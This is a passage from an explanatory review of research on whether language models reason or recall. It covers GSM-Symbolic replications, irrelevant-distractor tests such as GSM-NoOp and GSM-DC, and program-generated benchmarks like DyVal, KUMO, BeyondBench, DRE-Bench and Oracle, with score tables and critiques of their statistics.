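Once the statistical model allowed for number size, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight language models, but it didn't disappear. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, where 1 would mean no drop, and that of Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, rose only from 0.42 to 0.49. With so few original problems, a modest change in the estimate is enough to make a result lose significance. Larger numbers clearly matter for some models, but it is hard to say how much of the drop they cause.

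### Changing the worked examples

Długosz and colleagues also tried four new prompts on the eight models with significant drops. One prompt reworded the solutions in the eight worked examples. Another split them into three parts, listing the given quantities, the quantity to find and the solution. The other two, one with this three-part structure and one without it, asked for a short Python program so that the computer did the arithmetic.

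The table shows results for six of the models with the original prompt and three of the new ones. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on the originals, then on the variants.

| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Three-part solutions | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 19.0 / 12.0 | 21.0 / 10.9 | 12.0 / 14.5 | 14.0 / 13.4 |
| Phi-2 | 60.0 / 39.7 | 45.0 / 37.0 | 63.0 / 46.0 | 63.0 / 66.6 |
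| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 / 79.4 | 73.0 / 72.8 | 77.0 / 76.2 | 81.0 / 76.6 |
| Gemma2-9B (base) | 69.0 / 61.1 | 67.0 / 61.5 | 72.0 / 71.2 | 68.0 / 65.8 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 / 75.1 | 73.0 / 68.7 | 78.0 / 77.7 | 75.0 / 78.9 |
| Llama3-8B (base) | 55.0 / 47.4 | 21.0 / 16.6 | 16.0 / 13.2 | 48.0 / 55.1 |

Across the eight models and four new prompts, only four of the 32 comparisons showed a significant drop, and in eight others the model did better on the variants. The researchers conclude that the models fail for different reasons.

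Phi-2 is their example of weak arithmetic. When it wrote programs, its score on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6% and its drop disappeared. That fits weak arithmetic, but with the original prompt Phi-2 also often failed to give any answer. In one question, Liam rents a car from 3 PM to 9 PM with one free hour. Phi-2 kept doubling the hourly price and had not stopped by the forty-sixth paid hour.

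For Gemma-2B, the drop disappeared with three-part solutions. The researchers suggest that the model has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object, and that listing the quantities helps. But its score on the originals also fell, from 19% to 12%, which narrowed the gap more than its small improvement on the variants did. Scores this low provide little evidence.

Llama3-8B did so badly with the reworded and three-part prompts that its gap on them means little. It gave many empty answers, perhaps because it couldn't follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time.

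Długosz and colleagues suspect that Gemma2-9B and Mathstral rely on learned patterns, mainly because they found no other explanation. The results with three-part solutions give this some support. Gemma2-9B gained 10 points on the variants but only 3 on the originals, so it could solve many of the altered questions it had failed before. The results with the reworded prompt are less convincing. Gemma2-9B's drop shrank from 7.9 points to 5.5, and the change from significant to non-significant may be mostly noise.

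When the examples in the prompt were reworded, Phi-3.5-mini lost 14 points on the original GSM8K questions and less than 7 on the variants, which brought the two scores level. The researchers don't single out this pattern. A model that has memorized GSM8K questions might do especially well on them when the prompt has the familiar format, but a general sensitivity to formatting could also explain the result.

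### The original authors' reply

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a significance test and found that, for the great majority of models, the average score across the 50 altered sets differed significantly from the original score. The test treats the original score as exact, although it is a noisy result from 100 questions. For Phi-3.5-mini, the 5.9-point gap is therefore compared with an uncertainty of about half a point instead of more than three points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they don't think extensive testing adds much to their main argument.

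Their deeper objection is to treating answers as coin flips. They imagine a student who can solve every grade-school question but no high-school questions. On a test with ten of each, this student scores 10 every time, whereas the coin-flip model, with p = 0.5, would predict a variance of 5. In the same way, they argue, an ideal reasoner should get the same result on a question when only the names change, so its score would not vary at all. Gemma2-9B's score does vary, even though changing the names can't make the arithmetic harder.

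This is a good argument that the wording affects the models. Gemma2-9B always output the most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain the variation in its score. But this setting can also exaggerate the variation. Miller warns that removing the randomness from a model's answers may just turn that randomness into differences between questions. A model that would solve a problem on 60% of attempts with random sampling may, without it, always solve one wording and always fail another.

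The argument also sets a very high standard. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people make occasional slips, though they expect very few on questions this simple. A model that makes more slips is less reliable than an ideal reasoner, but it may still be reasoning. Inconsistency alone also doesn't explain a lower average. When only the names changed, five of the six models they tested did slightly better than on the original questions.

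### How much of the drop is left

The average drop replicated more closely than the results for individual models. The instruct version of Llama3-8B gained 0.6 points in the original study but lost 7.1 in the rerun by Długosz and colleagues, while Phi-2's loss grew from 11.6 points to 20.3. The average gap across the 20 models differs by only about half a point between the two studies. Changes to the model files or small differences in the prompts may explain the larger differences for individual models.

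Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 original questions, so adding more variants of them would not resolve it. A better test would use several hundred more templates, with number ranges that match those in the original questions.

The rerun covered only open models from 2024 or earlier with at most 27 billion parameters. It left out GPT-4o and the o1 models, and included no reasoning models. It therefore can't show whether current models have the same weakness.

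Kutakh's test of Claude Haiku 4.5 suggests that a small drop, 1.3 points in this case, can persist in a much stronger model. Of the 23 pairs in which its result changed, 18 were losses. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen about 1% of the time. But the pairs share templates, so the real evidence is weaker.

Other alterations have produced larger losses in newer models. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports significance tests for models including Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick on altered GSM8K questions. On the unfiltered questions, Grok 3's loss of 1.1% was not significant, but Llama 4 Maverick's loss of 1.4% was. With the strictest filter, the losses grew to 14.0% and 12.4%, both significant. The size of the drop depends heavily on which altered questions the researchers keep.

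## Irrelevant details added to questions

In Apple's study, Mirzadeh and colleagues found the largest drops when they added an irrelevant detail to each question, which lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points and some smaller models' scores by more than 55. When independent researchers rebuilt the test in 2026 and removed every question in which the added detail might reasonably affect the answer, the drop almost disappeared. On other tests, scores still fall when the detail is certain to be irrelevant, though mostly for older or smaller models.

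### The kiwi problem

The test is called GSM-NoOp ("no operation") because the added statement calls for no calculation. In its best-known question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

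The researchers added irrelevant statements to their GSM-Symbolic templates. In one question, Liam buys school supplies that now cost $291, and the solver must say how much he should pay. The question also includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year, and OpenAI's o1-preview wrongly took off 10% and answered $261.90. In another, a customer buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3, and plans to donate a few of each. The loaves cost $60 more than the muffins, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39.

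Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models turn statements into operations without understanding what the statements mean. They suspect that the training data contained similar problems in which details like the added ones did call for subtraction.

The table compares accuracy in percent with and without the irrelevant statement.

| Model | New names and numbers | With irrelevant statement | Gap in points |
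|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | 79.1 | 22.3 | 56.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

The paper's often-quoted drop of "up to 65%" matches the result for Phi-3-mini. The figure is in percentage points and is measured from the model's score of 83.7% on the full GSM8K test. The same templates without the extra statement are a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the model's score falls by 62.7 points, or about 78% in relative terms.

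The researchers also remark that newer models lost more than older ones. This is partly because weak models start with scores too low to fall far. Gemma-2B dropped only 3.5 points, but it started at 8.2%. Among the models in the table, the strongest lost the least.

### Showing the model what to ignore

Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the eight GSM8K examples in their usual prompt with eight solved versions of the test question, each with different numbers and without the irrelevant statement. A model could have answered correctly by copying the method in these examples. Several models' scores barely changed, although some models that were weaker on GSM8K improved considerably.

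They also gave the models eight examples from other GSM-NoOp questions, each with a solution that ignores an irrelevant statement. Llama3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. The researchers think the two results suggest a deeper fault that neither examples nor fine-tuning will easily fix.

The experiment with eight versions of the same question is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reader who sees a remark only in the ninth version could well conclude that it is meant to change the answer. Examples whose solutions ignore such remarks avoid this problem, but the results the paper describes for them come from two small models.

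An earlier test, GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), gave more hopeful results. Shi and colleagues, who released it in 2023, also found that irrelevant information in arithmetic problems sharply lowered scores. But telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did having it solve a problem several times and taking the most common answer.

Worked examples that contain irrelevant details can also lower accuracy. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) gave Llama-2 models 16 worked examples and added irrelevant details, called distractors, to a growing share of them. On simple problems, accuracy fell for both the 7-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model. On complex problems, only the smaller model clearly got worse. Phi-3's slight loss is therefore not so surprising, and it is weak evidence about whether the model could learn to ignore distractors.

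### An audit of the distractors

Apple did not release the GSM-NoOp questions, so outsiders can't check how many of them are ambiguous. Independent researchers rebuilt the test in March 2026 from 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each template. They had Claude Opus 4.6 add one irrelevant but plausible statement to each question, using the three examples in Apple's paper as a guide. They then discarded malformed results, which left 945 questions.

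They then ran GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with the original prompt format. On the full set of 945 questions, the earlier drop in scores returned at almost the same size.

Next, they had GPT-5.5 label each added statement as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labeled only 117 (12.4%) as truly irrelevant. On the questions with those statements, the three models scored 0 to 2 points lower than they did without distractors, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

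One statement that passed the audit was "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls", which changes no count. One that failed was "3 of Qasim's baskets were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which plausibly changes Qasim's points total. A model that adjusts for it is reading the question sensibly, and the official answer is doubtful. The researchers think such readings explain most of the drop. People rarely mention a number in a math problem for no reason, so a model that can't tell whether a detail matters may reasonably assume that it does.

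This account is convincing for the rebuilt test, but it is less clear how well it fits Apple's own questions. One is about what Liam should pay now, and last year's prices don't affect that. In another, subtracting the small kiwis from a count of kiwis is also hard to defend, even if a reader wonders why the question includes them.

The audit may also have been too strict. It removed a statement that some items had been on sale for €12 the month before, but kept one about unpaid days off in an earlier month. Last month's sale price seems no more relevant than last year's prices in Liam's question. If GPT-5.5 tended to label a statement ambiguous whenever a solver might be tempted to use it, the filter removed the hardest distractors along with the faulty ones, and the remaining questions were easy because of the filtering.

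Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the statements and kept 36% of them. The two auditors' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.32. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's particular choices. But Opus had written the statements and was also one of the models tested, so it may have kept the ones it could handle. This objection applies less to GPT-4o's result, since GPT-4o did not take part in the audit.

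The sample is also small. A model that gets 95% of 117 questions right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 89% to 98%, and that range doesn't account for questions that share a template. The test could easily miss a real loss of a few points, but not one of 30. The most useful addition would be to give the rejected questions to people. The questions would be at fault if people also adjusted Qasim's score, whereas the models would be at fault if people ignored the sale price and the models didn't.

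### Distractors chosen by hand

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt GSM-NoOp with more human involvement and still found large drops in scores. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three distractors for each template, and the researchers picked one that left the answer unchanged but was plausible enough to mislead. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 95.0% to 78.0%, and Gemma-2-9B from 85.9% to 55.6%.

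They also wrote a neutral clause for each question, using the same number in a way that suggests no calculation. With these clauses, Llama's score fell by only 5 points and Gemma's by less than 8. Neutral clauses without digits lowered each model's score by a point or less. Extra length and an extra number therefore explain only a small part of the drop, and most of it comes from what the distracting clause means.

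However, that result fits both explanations. A model would react to the meaning of the clause whether it mechanically turns remarks into operations or makes a sensible guess about an ambiguous question. Qu and Gomes read a random sample to confirm that the distractors didn't change the answers, but they also required that a distractor not be too easy to ignore, which favors borderline wording.

They then traced where the error arises inside Llama-3.3-70B, which processes text in 80 successive layers. They took pairs of questions in which the model had solved the neutral version but failed the distracting one. As the model processed the failed question, they overwrote its internal values for the question text with those from the solved version. Up to about layer 22, this fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect.

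Other experiments in the paper suggest that the model selects which operations to perform in these same layers, so the distractor seems to affect the choice of calculation rather than the arithmetic. Judging by the written output, the kiwi answers appear to follow the same pattern, since 44 + 58 + 83 does equal 185.

Attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another, and Qu and Gomes also identified 134 that made the model less likely to start using the irrelevant clause. When they doubled the output of these heads, the model solved 51% of the questions it had failed. When they did the same to a similar number of random heads from other layers, it solved 19%, so it must have been close to solving some of the questions already. Still, a model that had good reason to treat a remark as relevant would also choose a different calculation, so looking inside the model can't settle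 whether the question was fair.

### Details that cannot matter

A program can avoid the ambiguity by deciding what is relevant before it writes the question. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a test called GSM-DC. The program generates a network of quantities, some of which depend on others, and marks the ones needed for the answer. It then adds quantities that do not affect the answer and turns the whole network into sentences.

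In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The solver has to find the number of Meat Markets. The Engineering Campus also has 4 T&T Supermarkets, but the solution doesn't use that number.

On problems with five steps, Grok-3-Beta wrote fully correct working 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. These figures are not comparable to GSM-NoOp scores because the marking covers every step, so a solution can fail for including an unneeded quantity even if the final answer is right. Yang and colleagues report that final-answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high. Fifteen extra sentences also make a problem longer and harder to search through. The paper cites a standard psychological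 test in which people, too, become slower and less accurate as distractors increase.

GSM-DC shows that ambiguity can't be the only cause of such drops, and suggests that training can help. Yang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 30,000 of their problems. On problems with distractors and up to 15 steps, it wrote correct working 36% of the time after training without distractors and 78% after training with many of them. Both versions scored about 82% on problems without distractors. The benefit was much smaller on problems longer than any in the training set, where the score with distractors rose only from 13% to 19%.

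Two studies of math problems in Bangla found that irrelevant details lowered the scores of more recent models. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), which uses grade 6 to 8 problems, researchers added up to four such details to each problem. With two details, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each fell by about 20%. The researchers report that the models changed their reasoning to use the added details.

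*DAGGER* (2026) compared ordinary models with reasoning models. One small ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Reasoning models did much better but still lost 14 to 20 points, and they wrote about five times as much text per problem. The most harmful distractors were quantities that belonged to someone or something other than the question's subject. Ambiguous wording is a less likely explanation for these errors than for the dispute over Qasim's baskets, but unfamiliarity with Bangla may have made it harder for the models to keep track of what belonged to whom.

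## Problems generated from scratch by a program

Most of the tests described so far start from a published question, so the outline of the solution may already be in a model's training data. A program can instead make up the whole problem, calculate the answer and produce a new set for each run, so a model is very unlikely to have memorized the answers. On these dynamic benchmarks, strong models usually do well on small problems and much worse on large ones, so size seems to cause more of the drop than novelty. Models do worse when they must also discover the rules.

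### Turning a random tree into a question

*DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) generates problems with a three-part program. A generator creates a random structure, a set of constraints keeps it solvable and controls its difficulty, and a description function turns it into English.

The structure is a directed acyclic graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way links that never form a loop. For arithmetic problems, the graph is a tree. The bottom nodes hold random whole numbers from 1 to 10. Every other node holds an operation, such as addition or a square root, which the program applies to the values of the nodes below it. The value of the top node is the answer.

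Take a small tree with the leaves 7, 5 and 9. One node adds 7 and 5 to get 12, another takes the square root of 9 to get 3, and the root subtracts 3 from 12. The answer is 9. The program gives each node a meaningless name and writes one sentence about it. Slightly shortened, the whole problem reads:

> The value of aaa is 7. The value of aab is 5. aac is the sum of aaa and aab. The value of aad is 9. aae is the square root of aad. aaf is aac minus aae. What is aaf?

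Some constraints prevent impossible steps, such as dividing by zero. Others set the number of levels in the tree and branches at each node, or add extra links and irrelevant sentences. The program can also describe the leaves first, the root first, or the nodes in random order.

The same method produces six other kinds of problem. In one, the solver uses a tree to work out one of the coefficients in a pair of linear equations, then solves for the two unknowns. Three are logic problems, including "abductive" ones, in which the solver reasons back from a conclusion to a premise. For example, if "aaa or aab" implies aac, and aac is false, then aab must be false. The last two use a network of one-way links. In one, the solver must say whether one node can be reached from another, and in the other, find the path between two nodes with the highest total value.

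### How often a problem repeats

Zhu and colleagues give a formula for the chance that two independently generated trees are identical:

P = 1 / (k^((w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1)) × n^(w^(d−1)))

Here d is the number of levels, w the number of branches at each node, k the number of possible operations, and n the number of possible leaf values. A tree with four levels and two branches at each node has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 operations and 8 leaves, so two such trees match only if they agree at all 15 nodes. With 6 possible operations and 10 possible leaf values, the chance of a match is 1/(6^7 × 10^8), or about 3.6 × 10^−14. The paper's estimate of around 10^−15 is too low, but both figures are tiny. If the training data contained a billion such problems, the chance that one of them matched a given test question would be about 1 in 28,000.

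The formula treats every operation as having two inputs, but squares and square roots have only one. If the program picks the six operations equally often, about one four-level problem in 27 is a chain of three squares or square roots applied to a single number. Only 80 such chains exist. Allowing for one-input operations raises the chance of a match to roughly 1 in 50,000, mostly because of these chains. Problems that combine many numbers still almost never repeat.

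At the easiest level, a problem has one operation and at most two numbers. The formula then gives a chance of 1 in 600. Each test set contains 500 problems, so repeats are practically certain. Any large collection of web text also contains sums like 7 + 5, so only the unusual way of presenting them is new.

The formula also covers only exact copies, so it can't rule out that a model has practised similar calculations.

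### Scores at four levels of difficulty

For most of the arithmetic and logic tasks, the four difficulty levels use trees with two layers and two branches, three layers and two branches, three layers and three branches, and four layers and two branches. The networks have 7, 10, 15 or 20 nodes. The researchers generated 500 problems for each task and difficulty level, and repeated each test three times.

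The table shows accuracy in percent for two OpenAI models from June 2023, with the leaves of each tree described first.

| Task | GPT-4, easiest | GPT-4, hardest | GPT-3.5 Turbo, easiest | GPT-3.5 Turbo, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 98.0 | 79.3 | 95.0 | 72.4 |
| Linear equations | 56.3 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 13.8 |
| True-or-false logic | 100.0 | 96.0 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Deductive logic | 100.0 | 96.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
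| Reaching a node | 83.7 | 63.0 | 59.5 | 49.4 |
| Highest-value path | 37.3 | 16.7 | 29.5 | 5.1 |

GPT-4 solved almost all the easiest arithmetic and logic problems, so the strange node names and wording had little effect on its performance. Its arithmetic score fell as the trees grew, although the problems at every level came from the same generator and used the same kinds of sentences. A longer calculation gives a model more chances to make a mistake. In one problem, GPT-4 made a small multiplication error and answered 20.8167 instead of 20.8333. The answer was off by 0.08%, more than the 0.01% the marking allowed.

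People also found the larger problems hard. The researchers gave the hardest arithmetic and logic problems to 82 people with at least a bachelor's degree (though the paper's table of participants adds up to 100). Each person tried five problems of each kind. Both GPT models beat the human average on most tasks, so a falling score on larger trees doesn't show a weakness peculiar to language models.

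Scores on generated tests also depend heavily on how the problems are presented, which is unrelated to their novelty. On abductive problems at the second level, GPT-4 scored 78.8% when the text described the leaves first and 48.5% when it described the root first, although the logic and size of the problems were the same. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the hardest node-reaching problems from 49.4% to 81.8%, but lowered its score on linear equations from 14.9% to 2.4%.

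### Four models that scored zero

Flan-T5-large, phi-1.5, WizardMath-13B and Xwin-13B scored zero on every task, or "almost 0" according to the paper's appendix. All but Flan-T5-large had done very well on published benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that contamination or poor training data may explain the contrast.

The required answer format is a more likely explanation. Each prompt told the model to put its final answer between triple angle brackets. Some of the tasks have only two possible answers, true and false, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scores zero on these tasks is almost never giving an answer that the marking program accepts, which bad reasoning alone would not explain.

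On the node-reaching problems, Llama2-13B-chat answered "true" 40% to 60% of the time and almost never "false". The rest of its replies contained no answer. Its accuracy rose on some of the harder sets because it answered "true" more often.

Rescoring the four models' replies without the bracket rule would show whether they had reached any correct answers. Until someone does that, the zeros are poor evidence of contamination. The models may instead have scored zero because they were bad at following unfamiliar instructions.

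### A game of elimination

DyVal's problems are easy to check but read like computer code. *Generative evaluation of complex reasoning in large language models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced KUMO, a game with more natural problems, in which the model has to find the one true explanation among several.

In the medical version, the model plays a doctor with a list of possible diseases and a list of tests. A guidebook lists which diseases each test result rules out. For example, a high reading on a blood test might rule out diseases A and B, while a normal reading rules out C. The model chooses a test, sees the result, and then chooses another test or names the disease. It should identify the disease with as few tests as possible.

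A language model invents a setting, which can range from chemistry to identifying a creature that disrupts space and time. The model then lists about 50 possible explanations and 30 actions, and states which explanations each outcome of an action would rule out. For each game, a program draws a few explanations from the list and makes one of them true.

A SAT (satisfiability) solver then chooses the actions and their outcomes. It looks for a combination of true and false values that meets a list of conditions. Each action can have only one outcome, no outcome may rule out the true explanation, and each false explanation must be ruled out by at least one outcome. The solver must also stay within the permitted number of actions. These conditions guarantee that the game has a single answer and that the player can find it.

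Finally, a language model writes the guidebook. This is the weakest part of the process because the model can introduce mistakes, such as writing that a result confirms a disease when it only rules out others. Another model checks and corrects the text. Lin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3's score tended to improve more in settings where the checker had corrected more guidebooks, with a correlation of 0.68. Errors in the guidebooks therefore probably caused some of its earlier failures.

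### What the KUMO results show

The researchers generated 5,200 games in 100 settings. Easy games have 4 explanations and 6 actions, and hard games have 12 explanations and 16 actions. To save money, the researchers ran only 15 open models on all 100 settings, using easy games. All 23 models and 92 students from 72 universities played both easy and hard games in five settings.

Many models did better than the students on the easy games. On the hard ones, only the three reasoning models, o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reached about the students' level. The researchers excluded students who appeared to answer at random, which should have raised the human scores. But the students had to read a detailed English guidebook, which may have been harder for non-native speakers.

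GPT-4o found the right answer in 90.4% of the easy medical games and 56.4% of the hard ones. Part of this drop comes from having more wrong answers to choose from, since guessing would succeed 25% of the time in an easy game but only 8% in a hard one. GPT-4o also used about 1.4 times as many actions as the best strategy in the easy games and 2.6 times as many in the hard ones.

A long chain of thought helped mainly with the harder games. Across all 100 settings of easy games, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, succeeded 86% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, which is one, succeeded 83%. The researchers found that reasoning models needed fewer actions but sometimes overthought the easy games and reasoned their way to a wrong answer.

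Lin and colleagues conclude that language models can genuinely reason. The games were new, so the models could not have stored the answers, and the guidebook contained all the facts they needed. Scores on KUMO also correlated strongly with scores on other recent reasoning benchmarks, in some cases above 0.9.

This is good evidence against recall of stored answers, but it doesn't rule out a learned routine, because every setting has the same underlying game and eliminating possibilities one by one is a familiar method from puzzles and guessing games. Still, people solve new problems with familiar methods too. The better models were reasoning in the sense of using given facts to reach a new conclusion, but KUMO doesn't test reasoning in the sense of inventing a new method.

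Small models' scores are harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B and several others often wrote long, irrelevant replies that the program could not read as a move, so they sometimes failed before their reasoning was tested.

### Separating size from novelty

DyVal and KUMO compare small new problems with large new ones. Neither compares familiar and unfamiliar problems of the same size, which a test would need to do to measure the effect of novelty. Their easiest levels still provide a rough check. If novelty alone caused serious trouble, models should fail these levels too, but the better models do not.

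Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), a separate team from the one behind the functional version of MATH, provide much more data on this point in *BeyondBench*. They tested 101 models on 44 kinds of generated problem. In the easy suite, models do tasks such as adding up a list or finding its median, and in the medium suite they find the next number in a sequence. The hard suite consists of puzzles such as Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. A solver finds every correct solution to each puzzle, so a model gets credit for any of them.

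The researchers say that each task has more than 10^15 possible problems, but that number overstates the variety. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, they count different letters for the pegs as different problems, although the solution method is the same. Placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another is also a classic task, and a four-by-four board has only two solutions.

BeyondBench does avoid a common flaw in tests with large puzzles, requiring solutions longer than a model can write. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and eight take 255. At about 12 tokens, or word fragments, per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 3,060 tokens. The program estimates this length and reduces the number of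 disks if the answer would not fit within 85% of the model's limit. But the estimate leaves out the text a reasoning model writes while thinking, so such a model could still run out of space.

The table shows accuracy in percent for several models.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 88.4 | 61.6 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5 with tools | 97.3 | 81.7 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools | 82.4 | 58.7 | 42.1 |
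| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3 | 75.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.5 | 46.2 | 33.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.8 | 46.5 | 27.2 |

Srivastava and colleagues note that models scoring above 90% on GSM8K get only about 50% on generated problems. But their chart compares GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic, with the hard suite of difficult puzzles, so it can't show how much of the drop came from novelty. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 93% on the easy suite, which is much closer to GSM8K in difficulty.

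The Sudoku results distinguish better between the two explanations. Models solved 80% to 90% of newly generated four-by-four puzzles but fewer than 10% of newly generated nine-by-nine ones. Nine-by-nine is the more familiar size, the standard in newspapers, so unfamiliarity can't explain the drop.

The effect of tools also suggests that scores drop because of the problems' size rather than their newness. With a calculator, a program for running code, and web search together, GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, improved from 22.3% to 69.8% on the hard suite, even though the problems were just as new. Running code gave the largest improvements, while web search added only 0.3%. The models mostly needed help carrying out long procedures, and the answers were not available online.

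### Why scores can fall so suddenly

Srivastava and colleagues found that scores on some puzzles stay fairly high until the puzzles reach a certain size, then collapse. They take this as evidence that models cannot keep track of a long procedure or go back and correct it.

Part of such a collapse could come from small errors adding up over longer solutions. If a model makes each Tower of Hanoi move correctly 99% of the time, whatever the puzzle's size, it will get all 7 moves right for three disks 93% of the time, all 31 for five disks 73% of the time, and all 255 for eight disks only 8% of the time.

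Most of the open models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. A constant error rate doesn't fully explain this drop, because a model that succeeds 73% of the time with five disks would still succeed 53% of the time with six. The models probably made more errors per move as the puzzle grew, perhaps because they lost track of where the disks were. On puzzles with 127 moves, ordinary models typically went wrong around move 23 and reasoning models around move 89.

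Larger problems also aren't always harder. In cryptarithmetic, where letters stand for digits in a sum, GPT-OSS's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words became longer, perhaps because longer words give more clues about each letter. Its accuracy at coloring a network so that no linked points shared a color fell only from 100% to 77% as the network grew from 12 to 40 points. The number of steps that depend on one another seems to matter more than the amount of text or the number of objects.

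Some of the differences between models may come from the required answer format, as with DyVal's zeros. The math-specialized version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 12.6% on the hard suite, and the standard version scored 33.4%. The specialized version followed the format 78.2% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the standard version. The researchers attribute the lower score to mathematical training that doesn't suit these puzzles, but answers in the wrong format could account for much of it.

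### Rules the model must work out

The problems in DyVal, KUMO and BeyondBench include the rules. In *DRE-Bench*, a set of picture puzzles written as grids of numbers, the model has to infer the rule from a few examples. Each example shows a grid before and after a change, and the model must apply the same change to a new grid. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, wrote two programs for each of 36 tasks, one to generate the grid and one to apply the rule to find the answer.

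The tasks fall into four levels. The first involves simple properties such as size and number, and the second involves moving, rotating or reflecting shapes. The third requires sorting, grouping or planning, and the fourth uses ideas from physics such as gravity and the reflection of light. OpenAI's o1 scored 62%, 59%, 29% and 3% on the four levels. Claude 3.7 scored higher on the last two, with 44% and 8%. GPT-4o's score had already dropped to 10% on the second level.

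The programs can also make a puzzle larger without changing its rule, for example by moving a shape 30 squares instead of one. This can distinguish a model that can't find the rule from one that can't apply it at length. Scores barely changed when there were more objects to count, and the strongest models also handled longer movements and larger rotations well. In the planning puzzles, most models failed once the solution needed two steps.

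Almost all the models failed even the simplest form of the physics puzzles, so size can't be the main reason. The models may not have recognized the physical idea in a grid of numbers. The few examples may also have allowed more than one reasonable rule, in which case some wrong answers were sensible guesses.

Small changes to a rule had large effects on scores. Claude 3.7 solved 82% of the puzzles that moved a shape up and 95% of those that moved it down, but only 48% for left and 44% for right. The researchers suggest that models generally handle vertical movement better, although o1-mini did much better with left and right. A model receives the grid as lines of text, in which vertical and sideways movements produce quite different changes. These models do not seem to have learned one general rule for moving a shape in any direction, which a person presumably would.

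### Experiments on a hidden system

A test can also require a model to collect its own evidence. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Oracle, a benchmark of 96 systems that each take an input and return an output according to a hidden rule. A system may be a piece of code, an electronic circuit, a set of moving objects, a cipher, a puzzle or an opponent in a game.

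The model gets 10 or 20 turns to experiment. If the hidden rule is a cipher, for example, the model can submit any text and see the encrypted version. It must then encrypt texts it has not tried. Many of the hidden rules are well known, such as standard methods for sorting a list, so the new element is finding out which rule is at work.

Of the 32 models the researchers tried, 19 passed a short entry test and took the full benchmark, so the results leave out the weakest models. OpenAI's o3 did best in five of the six categories with 10 turns. It scored above 70% on most of the easy systems but only about 40% on the hard ones. The study appeared in 2026, but the models are from 2025 or earlier.

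Yin and colleagues argue that the models' main weakness was choosing poor experiments. Given an eight-input circuit, o4-mini mostly switched on one input at a time, which reveals little about how the inputs interact. Given a cipher that rearranges letters in a zigzag, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent several turns on single letters, which the cipher cannot rearrange. Both models then got every test question wrong.

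To check whether models learn from their experiments as they go, the researchers tested o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro under two conditions. In one, the models saw each result before choosing the next input. In the other, they chose all their inputs before seeing any results. A good experimenter should do much better in the first condition, but the models scored almost the same in both.

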